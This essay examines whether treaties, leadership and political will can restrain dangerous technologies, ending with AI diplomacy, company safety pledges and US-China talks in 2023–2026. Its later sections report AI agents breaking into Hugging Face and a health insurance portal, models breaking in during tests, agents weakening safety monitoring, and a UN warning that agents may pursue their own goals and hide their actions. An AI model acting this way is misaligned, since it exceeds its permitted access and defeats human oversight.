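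New START is the hardest case to classify, because outsiders cannot easily tell a leader who lacks political will from one who has judged the country's interests differently. Russia offered to keep the limits and the United States had not exceeded them, so it seems the two could easily have agreed to a short extension. The Elders would therefore say that political will was missing. But American officials no longer thought that a limit that left out China was in their interest.

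Kalfagianni and Young take a middle position in their review of 147 articles on environmental treaties. In the mercury negotiations, the UN's environment programme led many governments to see their own interests differently by giving them new information, particularly about trade. But this worked only in combination with the power of the United States, which changed its position after a change in domestic politics, and the efforts of the European Union and others who had wanted a treaty from the start. The missile treaty and the ozone treaty also combined ideas, power and interests.

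These eight cases cannot settle the matter. Even if leadership, norms, mechanisms and aligned interests were each simply present or absent, they could combine in 16 ways, more than eight cases can cover. The cases are also not independent, because Washington and Moscow were the main parties in five of them. The verdicts depend on when they are made, too. The germ weapons ban still looked like a success in 1978, as did the missile treaty in 1995.

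Bess himself gives a reason to be cautious about applying the nuclear cases to newer technologies. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large plants, and they leave radioactive traces. He expects engineered organisms and advanced AI to be far easier to make and hide, which would put them closer to the germ weapons that inspectors never looked for. Historians also choose famous cases. A case usually becomes famous because somebody at least tried to reach an agreement, and nobody keeps a list of the dangerous technologies that governments never discussed.

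## Statistical studies of treaties and political leaders

Statistical researchers can compare many more treaties and leaders than eight case histories cover, although they have to measure them more crudely.

In 2022 the international lawyer Steven Hoffman of York University in Toronto, the epidemiologist Mathieu Poirier and their colleagues published the first attempt to pool quantitative research on treaties of every kind. They went through 24,096 records from 11 databases and found 224 studies that measured what a treaty had achieved, Hoffman says in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 of the studies gave enough detail to pool, as Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, and the analysis covered 53 of the world's more than 250,000 treaties.

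The table combines the team's findings with counts of treaties reported in Down To Earth's *More harm than good*.

| Policy field | Treaties | With enforcement | Pooled result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 | Consistent effects in the intended direction |
| Environment | 5 | 2 | No measurable effect |
| Human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security | 28 | 0 | No measurable effect in any of the four fields |

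### How to compare tariffs with torture

The studies measured different outcomes, such as trade flows, pollution and political repression. The team put the results on one scale by converting each to a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. A treaty that cut a pollutant by 6%, with a standard error of 3 percentage points, would have a Z of 2, as would a trade treaty that raised trade by 40%, with a standard error of 20 points. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if Z is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

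A Z-statistic measures how clearly an effect stands out from the noise, but not how large or valuable it is. With four times as many independent observations, the standard error halves and Z doubles, even if the treaty's effect is the same. Economists have yearly trade figures for thousands of pairs of countries, while wars are rare and governments hide torture. Part of the gap between trade and the other fields may therefore come from better trade data. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, acknowledge that many treaties in the other fields "have either not worked or have been insufficiently studied".

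The result for trade has mostly held up in later work. *Does the WTO Promote Trade?* (2025) pools 2,547 estimates from 71 papers on the World Trade Organization and its predecessor. On average, the estimates show a significant increase in trade, but they vary widely in size and some are negative.

Trade and finance treaties worked whether or not they had an enforcement mechanism. This is consistent with the view that treaties succeed where interests already align, since members usually gain from trade and can retaliate with tariffs if another member breaks its promises.

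### The evidence on enforcement

For treaties outside trade and finance, the team compared four features: information sharing, monitoring, complaint procedures and enforcement. Enforcement was the only one associated with better results. Poirier defined enforcement as a specific sanction or consequence, such as a fine or expulsion, that a court, committee or other legal authority can impose.

This finding rests on little evidence. By Down To Earth's counts, only two of the 33 treaties outside trade and finance had enforcement, and both were environmental. Some other difference between those two and the rest could explain why they did better. No security treaty in the sample had enforcement, so the comparison doesn't directly show whether penalties would improve an agreement on weapons.

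The definition of enforcement also matters. The team's published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, listed "naming and shaming" among the enforcement mechanisms it would examine, a broader definition than Poirier's later one. With so few cases, reclassifying a single treaty might change the result. Under the later definition, the 1987 missile treaty would count as unenforced, because each side feared the other's missiles rather than a court. Game theorists expect self-enforcing agreements like this to be the most important kind between great powers.

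For the same reason, monitoring's poor results don't show that inspections are useless. Under many human rights treaties, monitoring consists of a committee reading reports that governments write about themselves, whereas inspectors who count missiles at a base give a rival information it can act on.

Governments also choose which penalties to accept. The pooled comparison overstates the effect of penalties if governments agree to them mainly where they expect to comply anyway, and understates it if they insist on them mainly where cheating is most tempting. The correlation doesn't show which of these is more common.

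### States that would have behaved anyway

The same problem affects the decision to join a treaty at all. Beth Simmons had found that members of the International Monetary Fund that promised not to restrict certain payments abroad behaved better afterwards. In 2005, Jana von Stein replied that much of the difference came from which countries chose to make the promise. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, answered that a treaty can both screen its members and constrain them, so evidence of screening does not show that the promise had no effect. They also disputed von Stein's statistical method.

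With human rights treaties, the bias may be in the opposite direction. Hoffman's team found the worst results for the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, whose members had worse human rights practices and, strangely, more child labour. One study found that countries were less likely to torture a year after signing the convention against torture, while another found that signatories were more likely to. The team suggests that repressive governments sign such treaties for diplomatic rewards and face few consequences if they ignore them. But Richard Nielsen and Beth Simmons found almost no rewards for countries that ratified human rights treaties.

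Some of the apparent harm may not be real. Chilton and Posner (2018), in *Treaties and Human Rights*, warn that two unrelated trends can look connected because both change over time. They cite Christopher Fariss's work on how the standards for judging governments have changed. If monitors become stricter while more countries join a treaty, its members' ratings will fall even if their conduct stays the same.

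Treaties negotiated among fewer countries seemed to have larger effects, as Barrett's theory would suggest, though the WTO shows that a treaty with many members can still be effective. Studies found the largest effects around the time of signing, much smaller ones after ratification and none after a treaty came into legal force. Hoffman and Poirier think that negotiations change behaviour through publicity and contact between officials, which is roughly what supporters of appeals hope for. Alternatively, governments may sign when they have already decided to change. In either case, the timing does not fit well with the emphasis on enforcement, because a treaty's penalties normally apply only once it is in force.

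Hoffman wanted negotiators to use the findings immediately, and named the pandemic and plastics treaties as places to start. WHO members then adopted a pandemic agreement without penalties. The plastics talks broke down in August 2025 for the second time. A *Nature* comment by Rak Kim and Peter Bridgewater, summarised in Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed*, describes environmental treaty-making as being in "institutional paralysis", with many meetings and little effect. Better evidence that penalties help does not give governments a reason to accept penalties they dislike.

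### Did the tobacco treaty reduce smoking?

WHO members adopted the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control in 2003, and by 2019 it bound 181 countries. It promotes measures such as tobacco taxes, advertising bans and smoke-free public places, but has no enforcement mechanism. Cigarette consumption per adult had been falling worldwide since about 1985, so simply comparing the years before and after 2003 would overstate the treaty's effect.

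In *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues (2019) examined whether the decline in cigarette consumption sped up after the treaty. They used figures from 1970 to 2015 for 71 countries, which account for more than 95% of the world total.

They first used an interrupted time series, fitting a straight line to the yearly changes in consumption before the treaty and then looking for a jump or a bend in the line afterwards. The line implied that the average adult smoked about 30 fewer cigarettes in 2003 than the year before. After 2003 the estimated yearly fall shrank by 24 cigarettes, the opposite of the treaty's aim. But the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall 1 cigarette larger to one 49 smaller, so the change could be due to chance. The slope of the line did not change significantly either.

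For the second method, the researchers worked out how consumption had varied with each country's economy, politics, tobacco industry and level of development before 2003. They used this to predict how much people would have smoked without the treaty. In 2008 the average adult smoked 150 more cigarettes than predicted. Only a gap of more than 364 cigarettes would have fallen outside the model's 95% prediction interval, so a treaty that cut consumption by 200 cigarettes a year could have gone undetected.

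The world average also combined opposite results from richer and poorer countries. By 2013 adults in high-income countries smoked over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than the model predicted, while those in low- and middle-income countries smoked over 500 more. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that tobacco companies moved their marketing to countries with weaker rules. Rising incomes also made cigarettes more affordable there. The European Union required countries that wanted to join to adopt strict tobacco laws.

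The results were similar when the researchers started from 1999, when negotiations began, or from the year each country became bound by the treaty. They had no unaffected countries to compare with members, because almost every country joined and companies operate across borders. They also concede that ten years may be too short. The measures reduce smoking where governments carry them out, but it is uncertain how much the treaty added. *The WHO FCTC’s lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* reports that the convention greatly helped Uruguay defend its tobacco rules before an international tribunal, a benefit that a global average would hardly register.

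### Which catastrophes the law covers

No statistical study can measure the effect of a treaty that nobody has written. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) reprints a 2019 survey of the rules and institutions for global catastrophic risks. The table lists the main threats.

| Threat | In place in 2019 | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Many treaties, with inspectors for nuclear material | Further disarmament; plans for the aftermath |
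| Biological weapons | A global ban | Verification; staff to follow the science |
| Climate change | UN convention and the Paris Agreement | Strong compliance rules; a response to sudden tipping points |
| Cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight | A ban on hostile use; a non-binding moratorium | Binding rules for civilian research and use |
| AI with human-level abilities or beyond | Voluntary work by companies and experts | Any direct international law |
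| Asteroid impact | Networks that search for asteroids and plan how to deflect them | Preparation for an impact |
| Super-volcanic eruption | Networks of scientists | A responsible global body; full monitoring; preparation |

Rhodes and Kemp write that even where treaties exist, the institutions often lack clear means of enforcement and have largely failed to solve the underlying collective action problem. They found no central body with the power to foresee global catastrophic risks or coordinate a response to them. Budgets also differ enormously. The organisation that oversees the ban on chemical weapons had about 500 staff and €70 million a year, while the support unit for the ban on biological weapons had three people.

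Space agencies share their asteroid data openly, and this works fairly well. Governments have done less about super-volcanic eruptions, even though these occur about once every 17,000 years, compared with once every several hundred thousand years for a globally catastrophic asteroid impact. Rivalry cannot explain the difference, because no country gains an advantage over its rivals by neglecting either danger. Lack of attention and money probably can, and a volcano is also harder to stop than an asteroid is to deflect.

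A survey of this kind records what the law covers on paper, and some of it is out of date. For example, the last limits on American and Russian long-range warheads have since lapsed. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (2026) argues that governments do not need a new treaty to require companies that make custom DNA to screen for dangerous sequences, because the biological weapons ban and a Security Council resolution already provide a legal basis and need only clarification. But according to the article, even this clarification would struggle to win consensus.

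### Leaders who died in office

Comparing how countries did under different leaders is not enough to show whether leaders matter, because a change of leader may result from economic trouble rather than cause it. *National Leadership and Economic Growth* points out that voters tend to remove presidents during recessions and that coups are less likely when the economy is growing.

In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Jones and Olken studied leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. They excluded assassinations, which unrest might have caused. They identified 57 deaths with enough data among the national leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, and compared average economic growth in the five years before each death with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death.

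They asked whether growth changed by more than it usually does from one five-year period to the next, not whether it rose or fell, since a death may remove a good leader or a bad one. The average change was in fact close to zero.

Growth changed more than usual around the leaders' deaths. In these countries, growth had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points from year to year. If leaders made no difference, the variance of the change between two five-year averages would be 2 × 6²/5 = 14.4. Around the deaths it was 31% higher, an excess of about 4.5. The old leader and the new one each contribute half of that, or about 2.25, which is the square of 1.5. Assuming that successors are no more like their predecessors than other leaders are, a leader one standard deviation better than average therefore adds about 1.5 percentage points to growth every year, which is a very large effect.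 The statistical evidence is respectable but not overwhelming, since the probability of such a result by chance was 6% in one test and 2% in the other.

The effect came from autocracies. Across 29 deaths of autocrats, the same calculation gives 2.1 points a year, while Jones and Olken found no detectable effect across 22 deaths of democratic leaders. Among autocracies, the evidence was strongest in countries with no political parties. In Mozambique, the economy shrank by an average of 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who established a one-party communist state. After he died in a plane crash in 1986, it grew by 2.4% a year.

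Whom voters elect may still matter despite this finding. Twenty-two deaths are few, and a modest effect could easily go undetected. The method also detects only differences between a leader and the successor, and when a president or prime minister dies, the successor often comes from the same party. An election that brings the opposition to power may change far more.

Growth is also a poor stand-in for restraint over technology. An autocrat can end a ruinous farm policy alone, but a government that gives up a weapon has to consider what its rivals will do. Jones and Olken also found that autocrats strongly affected inflation, but found no persuasive effect on government spending, trade or armed conflict. Conflict is the closest of these to the subject of the appeals, but wars are so rare that the study might have missed a real effect.

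The Soviet Union was not in their sample, but Gorbachev came to power because three Soviet leaders in a row had died in office. The missile treaty that followed is only one case, but it suggests that a leader with few constraints at home can affect arms restraint as well as economic growth.

However, it is unwise to rely on unconstrained power. Jones and Olken remark that democratic institutions might have prevented Robert Mugabe's disastrous policies in Zimbabwe but might also have held back Deng Xiaoping's successful ones in China. A country can recover from a leader's bad economic policies, as Mozambique did. The case for checks, such as the second and third approvals required on the submarine B-59, is much stronger when a single decision could kill a large part of humanity, even though the same checks may slow down a leader like Gorbachev.

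## AI diplomacy and company pledges from 2023 to 2026

Governments began negotiating seriously about the dangers of advanced AI only in 2023. The record is short, and nobody can observe how the same three years would have gone without the summits and pledges. Outsiders can still roughly test the critics' forecasts by comparing the dated public promises that governments and companies made with their later conduct.

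### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The British government held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. All 28 countries that attended, including the United States and China, signed a declaration with the European Union. They acknowledged that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and promised to study the risks together. Britain and the United States each announced a government institute to test models, but companies could decide whether to give the institutes access.

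| Summit | Who signed the main texts | Who held back | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Nobody who attended | No |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU | China joined the ministers' talks but did not sign | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India | United States and Britain | No |
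| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States, Britain and China | No leading AI power | No |

The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement in Paris for partly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and warned against heavy regulation. British officials complained that the text was too vague about global governance and too weak on national security. A year later, in New Delhi, both countries signed a declaration whose commitments were all voluntary. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said at the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

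Barrett's theory predicts that treaties of this kind will seldom both attract many members and demand much of them. The number of countries signing the summit declarations roughly tripled between 2023 and 2026, while the subject widened from catastrophic risk to jobs, access and economic growth. But the Bletchley declaration also demanded little, so there were few strong commitments to give up as more countries signed.

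*What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13 documents on AI that international bodies issued between 2018 and August 2025. Only the EU's AI Act, which applies within the EU, placed legal duties on companies. By March 2026, eighteen countries and the EU had signed a Council of Europe convention on AI, which would be the first binding treaty on the subject, but none had ratified it.

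In a 2024 letter, the Elders asked governments to "start to build" global governance of AI. Governments had already held conferences on the subject by then, which could count as a start.

### What the companies promised and did

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined over the next year. They promised, among other things, to test models for dangers before release, report publicly on the models' abilities and limits, and protect the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from thieves, who could copy the model and run it.

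In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored companies on the eight promises, giving credit only for conduct that the companies had disclosed publicly. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. The first seven companies averaged 69%, the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%, and Apple, which joined last, scored 13%.

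The companies scored worst on the security of model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17%, so the other five averaged about 54%. A zero means that neither the public nor a competitor could tell whether the company had kept its promise, and competitors that cannot tell have less reason to keep their own promises. A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, since it may have good reasons to keep its defences secret.

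Sixteen companies made commitments at the Seoul summit, and four more companies joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, stating the level of severe risk it would consider intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. These commitments were closer to a mechanism because they specified an actor, a deadline and a condition for stopping. But each company set its own limit, judged for itself whether it had reached that limit, and faced no penalty for ignoring it.

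*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the French non-profit SaferAI, scored the 12 frameworks available by late 2025 on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 52%. Hardly any framework gave a numerical limit on acceptable risk or a clear threshold for pausing development, though setting such limits was the main point of the Seoul promise.

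The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. For the December 2025 edition, eight outside experts graded eight companies from A to F, using 35 indicators in six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek got a D, and Alibaba a D−. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses people. The institute campaigns against building superintelligence and chose the indicators, so the low grades partly reflect its view of what safety requires.

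OpenAI's 83% measures whether the company did what it promised, while the frameworks' 35% measures whether the promises were adequate, so a company can score highly on the first measure even if its promises are weak.

Nobody had the authority to settle disputes over the Seoul promises. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but did not publish a safety document about it until weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them, and the dispute went no further.

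Anthropic's behaviour in 2026 nearly fits the critics' first forecast, that companies will break promises nobody enforces, but the company changed its promise openly before breaking it. In 2023 it had pledged not to train more powerful models unless it had adequate safeguards in place. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, TIME reported. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

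But seven months later Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown anyway, while warning that Chinese companies might pull ahead. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also scaled back development that month and wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). So two leading rivals showed some restraint without any agreement. But a slowdown with no fixed terms is easy to end, and competitors have no way to measure it.

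### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and publish yearly reports on AI's opportunities and risks, with shorter briefs in between. The Assembly limited their work to non-military uses of AI and told them not to prescribe policy. It appointed the experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

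The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026, mainly warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also said that policymakers need evidence to govern AI well, but that by the time they get it, it may be too late to act. Tegmark had made a similar point as an individual scientist in a 2016 essay, whereas the panel's 40 experts had a mandate from the governments they were addressing.

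Governments discussed the findings in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The diplomats who chaired it reported in September that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of governance, which make up most of what governments would have to settle before writing rules. The second dialogue is on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the dialogue's chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must also lead talks between governments to agree on "common understandings" for a UN review that September. Even if they succeed, governments will have taken almost four years since Bletchley to agree on a list of priorities.

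The first brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI dealt with an incident in the summer of 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was evaluating them. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), released on 21 September, co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that researchers had long named three conditions for losing control of AI: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory.

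The experts' default explanation was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards had not kept up with capabilities. The experts were more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly violate safety instructions and hide what they have done. They did not predict a severe loss of control, but they did not take the uncertainty as reassurance either.

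Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, questions the independence of the UN's AI panel in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He points out that four of the 40 experts have their main jobs at large American technology companies. The General Assembly's resolution was also vague and did not say how the panel should make its rules. On the UN's climate panel, by contrast, member states set rules on conflicts of interest and approve summaries line by line. This gives governments a stake in the findings, but a full cycle of climate reports takes six or seven years. An AI panel that slow would describe models no longer in use. Oweke adds that the short briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the yearly reports, and the brief on OpenAI appeared as an "advance unedited version".

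Oweke wrote in June, before the panel had published anything. The panel has since assessed OpenAI's incident bluntly in a brief, which is some evidence that the four industry members have not silenced the rest, though one brief cannot show much about future ones.

Another complaint is that the panel defines AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning objectives or the people who set them. In 2019 the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, described AI as working towards "human-defined objectives", but it dropped those words in 2023. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the panel's wording draws attention to what a system does and away from the companies that designed it. He adds that warnings about extinction are free advertising for the industry, which is similar to Landau-Taylor's claim that alarm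 about AI attracts people to build it.

The criticism of the definition is reasonable, but the definition may have little practical effect. A scientific report does not determine who is liable for damage, and Salvaggio himself quotes a passage in which the experts attribute harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment. In the September brief, they blamed neglected security and training methods, which are both human choices. The wording would do more harm if legislators copied it into liability laws.

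### The channel between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Official talks on AI then stopped for about two years. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls the gap remarkable, given how fast AI was developing and how many incidents were occurring.

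At a meeting in Beijing in mid-May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to restart US-China talks on AI. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, counted planned talks on "AI protocols" among the meeting's three most important achievements, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. China's commerce ministry said a first session had taken place during trade talks in the United States in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

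At their summit in Washington on 24 and 25 September, the two presidents agreed to hold a regular dialogue, with the next meeting due by November, and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. They also agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. The two militaries would draw up a separate memorandum on crisis communications, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

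A warning channel could help even between governments that distrust each other. If an AI agent from one country attacks a power company in the other, an early call explaining that it was an accident might prevent retaliation. Both sides would want that, and neither would have to give up an advantage. But each would have to report its own failures, and a government may hesitate to tell its main rival that one of its best models is out of control.

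The presidents also left most of the details open. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough, or what each side would have to tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported in mid-November that public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. These accounts do not suggest that either side would face a penalty for staying silent.

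It was also unclear who should talk to whom. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that many Chinese ministries and agencies have a stake in AI, but none has clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models. The American government began building a classified evaluation process in June, but participation is voluntary and several agencies want to lead it. The analyst Paul Triolo hoped that the dialogue could define red lines for cyberattacks, biosecurity and military escalation. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* responds that this is too much to expect from the next phase, and that regular meetings between technical experts would be a more realistic aim.

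On 10 November, Bessent went further, saying he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

Neither government had publicly confirmed by early December that the promised November session took place, though the experts may have met privately. Trump and Xi talked about AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but they had announced an exchange between experts. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's call for closer communication on AI's safety risks but does not mention a session of the dialogue. Bessent did not report one either when he returned.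 *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry did announce a 13 November video meeting of the two countries' new Board of Trade.

Bessent instead described a new understanding on military AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first says that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The first promise would cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only the start of a campaign. In Xinhua's account, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control and did not mention armed forces.

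*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Compliance would be harder to verify than with missiles, which inspectors can count. A country under attack cannot tell from the wreckage whether an officer approved the strike, or whether that officer had an hour to consider it or only three seconds. The 2024 understanding had the same weakness, but it covered only one kind of decision, which leaders already guard closely.

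### Did action follow harm?

The critics' third forecast was that governments would act only after a disaster. Several incidents in 2026 make it possible to compare the dates.

| Date in 2026 | Incidents and disclosures | Agreements and restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 13–15 May | | Trump and Xi agree to start an AI dialogue |
| June | An OpenAI agent breaches an Australian health insurance portal | |
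| Summer | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | |
| 1–7 July | | UN panel's preliminary report; Geneva dialogue |
| 30 July–9 September | Anthropic discloses four break-ins by its models during tests | |
| 18 August | | OpenAI announces a two-week pause of some training |
| September | Australia's government learns of the June breach | Anthropic announces a slowdown |
| 20 September | | OpenAI pauses its most capable models until 1 October |
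| 21–25 September | UN brief on the Hugging Face incident | Security Council hears AI executives; Trump and Xi agree on an incident channel |
| 20 October | OpenAI reports that agents weakened its safety monitoring | |
| 19 November | | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |

OpenAI's second pause is the clearest link between harm and action, because the company gave an incident as the reason. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI wrote that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. When OpenAI resumed work, it kept frontier training off the live internet and installed a system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The first pause, which Axios reported in August, covered only some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.

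The link between these incidents and the agreements between governments is weaker. Trump and Xi decided in May to start talking about AI, before most of the incidents became public. The idea of an incident channel became prominent in September, so the summer's events may have prompted it, but other developments may have too. The two governments were extending a trade truce, and employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for "pacing the frontier", according to ThePrint. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, said in the same article that the Chinese side was worried about weak American regulation of the most advanced models.

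The number of incidents is another reason for caution about linking them to agreements. Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October, and Anthropic had disclosed four break-ins of its own. With at least 23 cases in about half a year, almost any agreement in the autumn would have come soon after one, even if the incidents had no influence on it. People in power may also learn of an incident long after it happens. Australia's government heard about the June breach about three months later, so the breach could not have influenced Australian policy in July.

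None of these incidents was a disaster. According to Information Age, Australia's prime minister called the breach completely unacceptable but its direct effects minor. OpenAI therefore acted on warning signs, which gives some support to the commenter who argued, in reply to Landau-Taylor, that AI would do limited damage before it did irreversible damage. The UN panel also came about a year before the incidents, and the EU passed its binding AI Act in 2024, so the forecast is too strong as a general rule.

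But a warning did not lead to much, either. OpenAI paused once for two weeks and once for eleven days. Both pauses fell far short, in length, membership and outside checks, of the year-long pause that Dasdan would have counted as evidence against the paper's pessimism. By December 2026, no government had accepted a binding international limit on AI. Bills for national rules were before the US Congress, but none had become law.

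Rivalry between Washington and Beijing continued throughout. Trump said in September that "whoever wins with AI wins". Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe but valued AI too much as a way to compete to take aggressive action together. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Those restrictions name the products and require licences, so they are far more specific than the understanding on military AI. They fit the forecast that governments will rely mainly on measures that need no agreement from a rival. It is too early to know whether they have made either country safer.

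## What surveys, forecasts and insiders say about political will

People who doubt that governments will act on catastrophic risks may be right. But their doubt may also help cause the inaction they predict, because people who match their efforts to others' do less when they expect little from them. Polls give a fair picture of what the public wants. Officials' beliefs are harder to find out, and much of the evidence comes from people who lobby them.

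### What voters want and what they vote on

In late September 2026, around the time of the Trump–Xi summit in Washington, the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research polled 2,140 American adults. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said it was too fast. According to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Trump opposes a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage. Respondents rated human control and competition with China separately, so the results do not show which goal they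 would sacrifice for the other.

The summer's incidents had no obvious effect on opinion. In February, 63% of Americans had said that AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, and YouGov found 71% in May. The pollsters used different methods and answer options, which could mask a small shift in opinion but probably not a large one.

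Americans have much less confidence that anyone will act on their concerns. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. 23% said the Democrats would do a better job and 21% said the Republicans would, while 39% trusted neither.

Support for international rules extends beyond the United States. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. About 70% said that AI needs regulation, and roughly three-quarters wanted international laws. But *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), a survey of 25 countries, found that a median of 37% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 27% trusted China, compared with 53% for the European Union. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore depend on the two least trusted of the three.

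Few American voters base their vote on AI. In the November 2026 midterms, about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue and three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI came last among the issues driving people's votes, at 1%. Yet the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests over data centres, according to Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026).

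These results are compatible because a voter who wants stricter AI rules still has to choose a candidate, and will usually choose on the economy. A representative who blocks a popular AI bill therefore risks few votes. A ballot measure covers a single issue, so the same voter can act on a concern that would never decide a congressional race. But someone may vote against a data centre because of electricity prices without having any view on superintelligence. At a post-election webinar that Mills covered for *Newsweek*, Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said voters were angrier about a world slipping out of their control than about any specific effect of AI.

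### Underestimating other people

The best evidence that people are too cynical about each other comes from climate research. *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. The survey asked whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, and what share of their fellow citizens would do so. Worldwide, 69% said they were willing, but on average people guessed that only 43% of their fellow citizens were.

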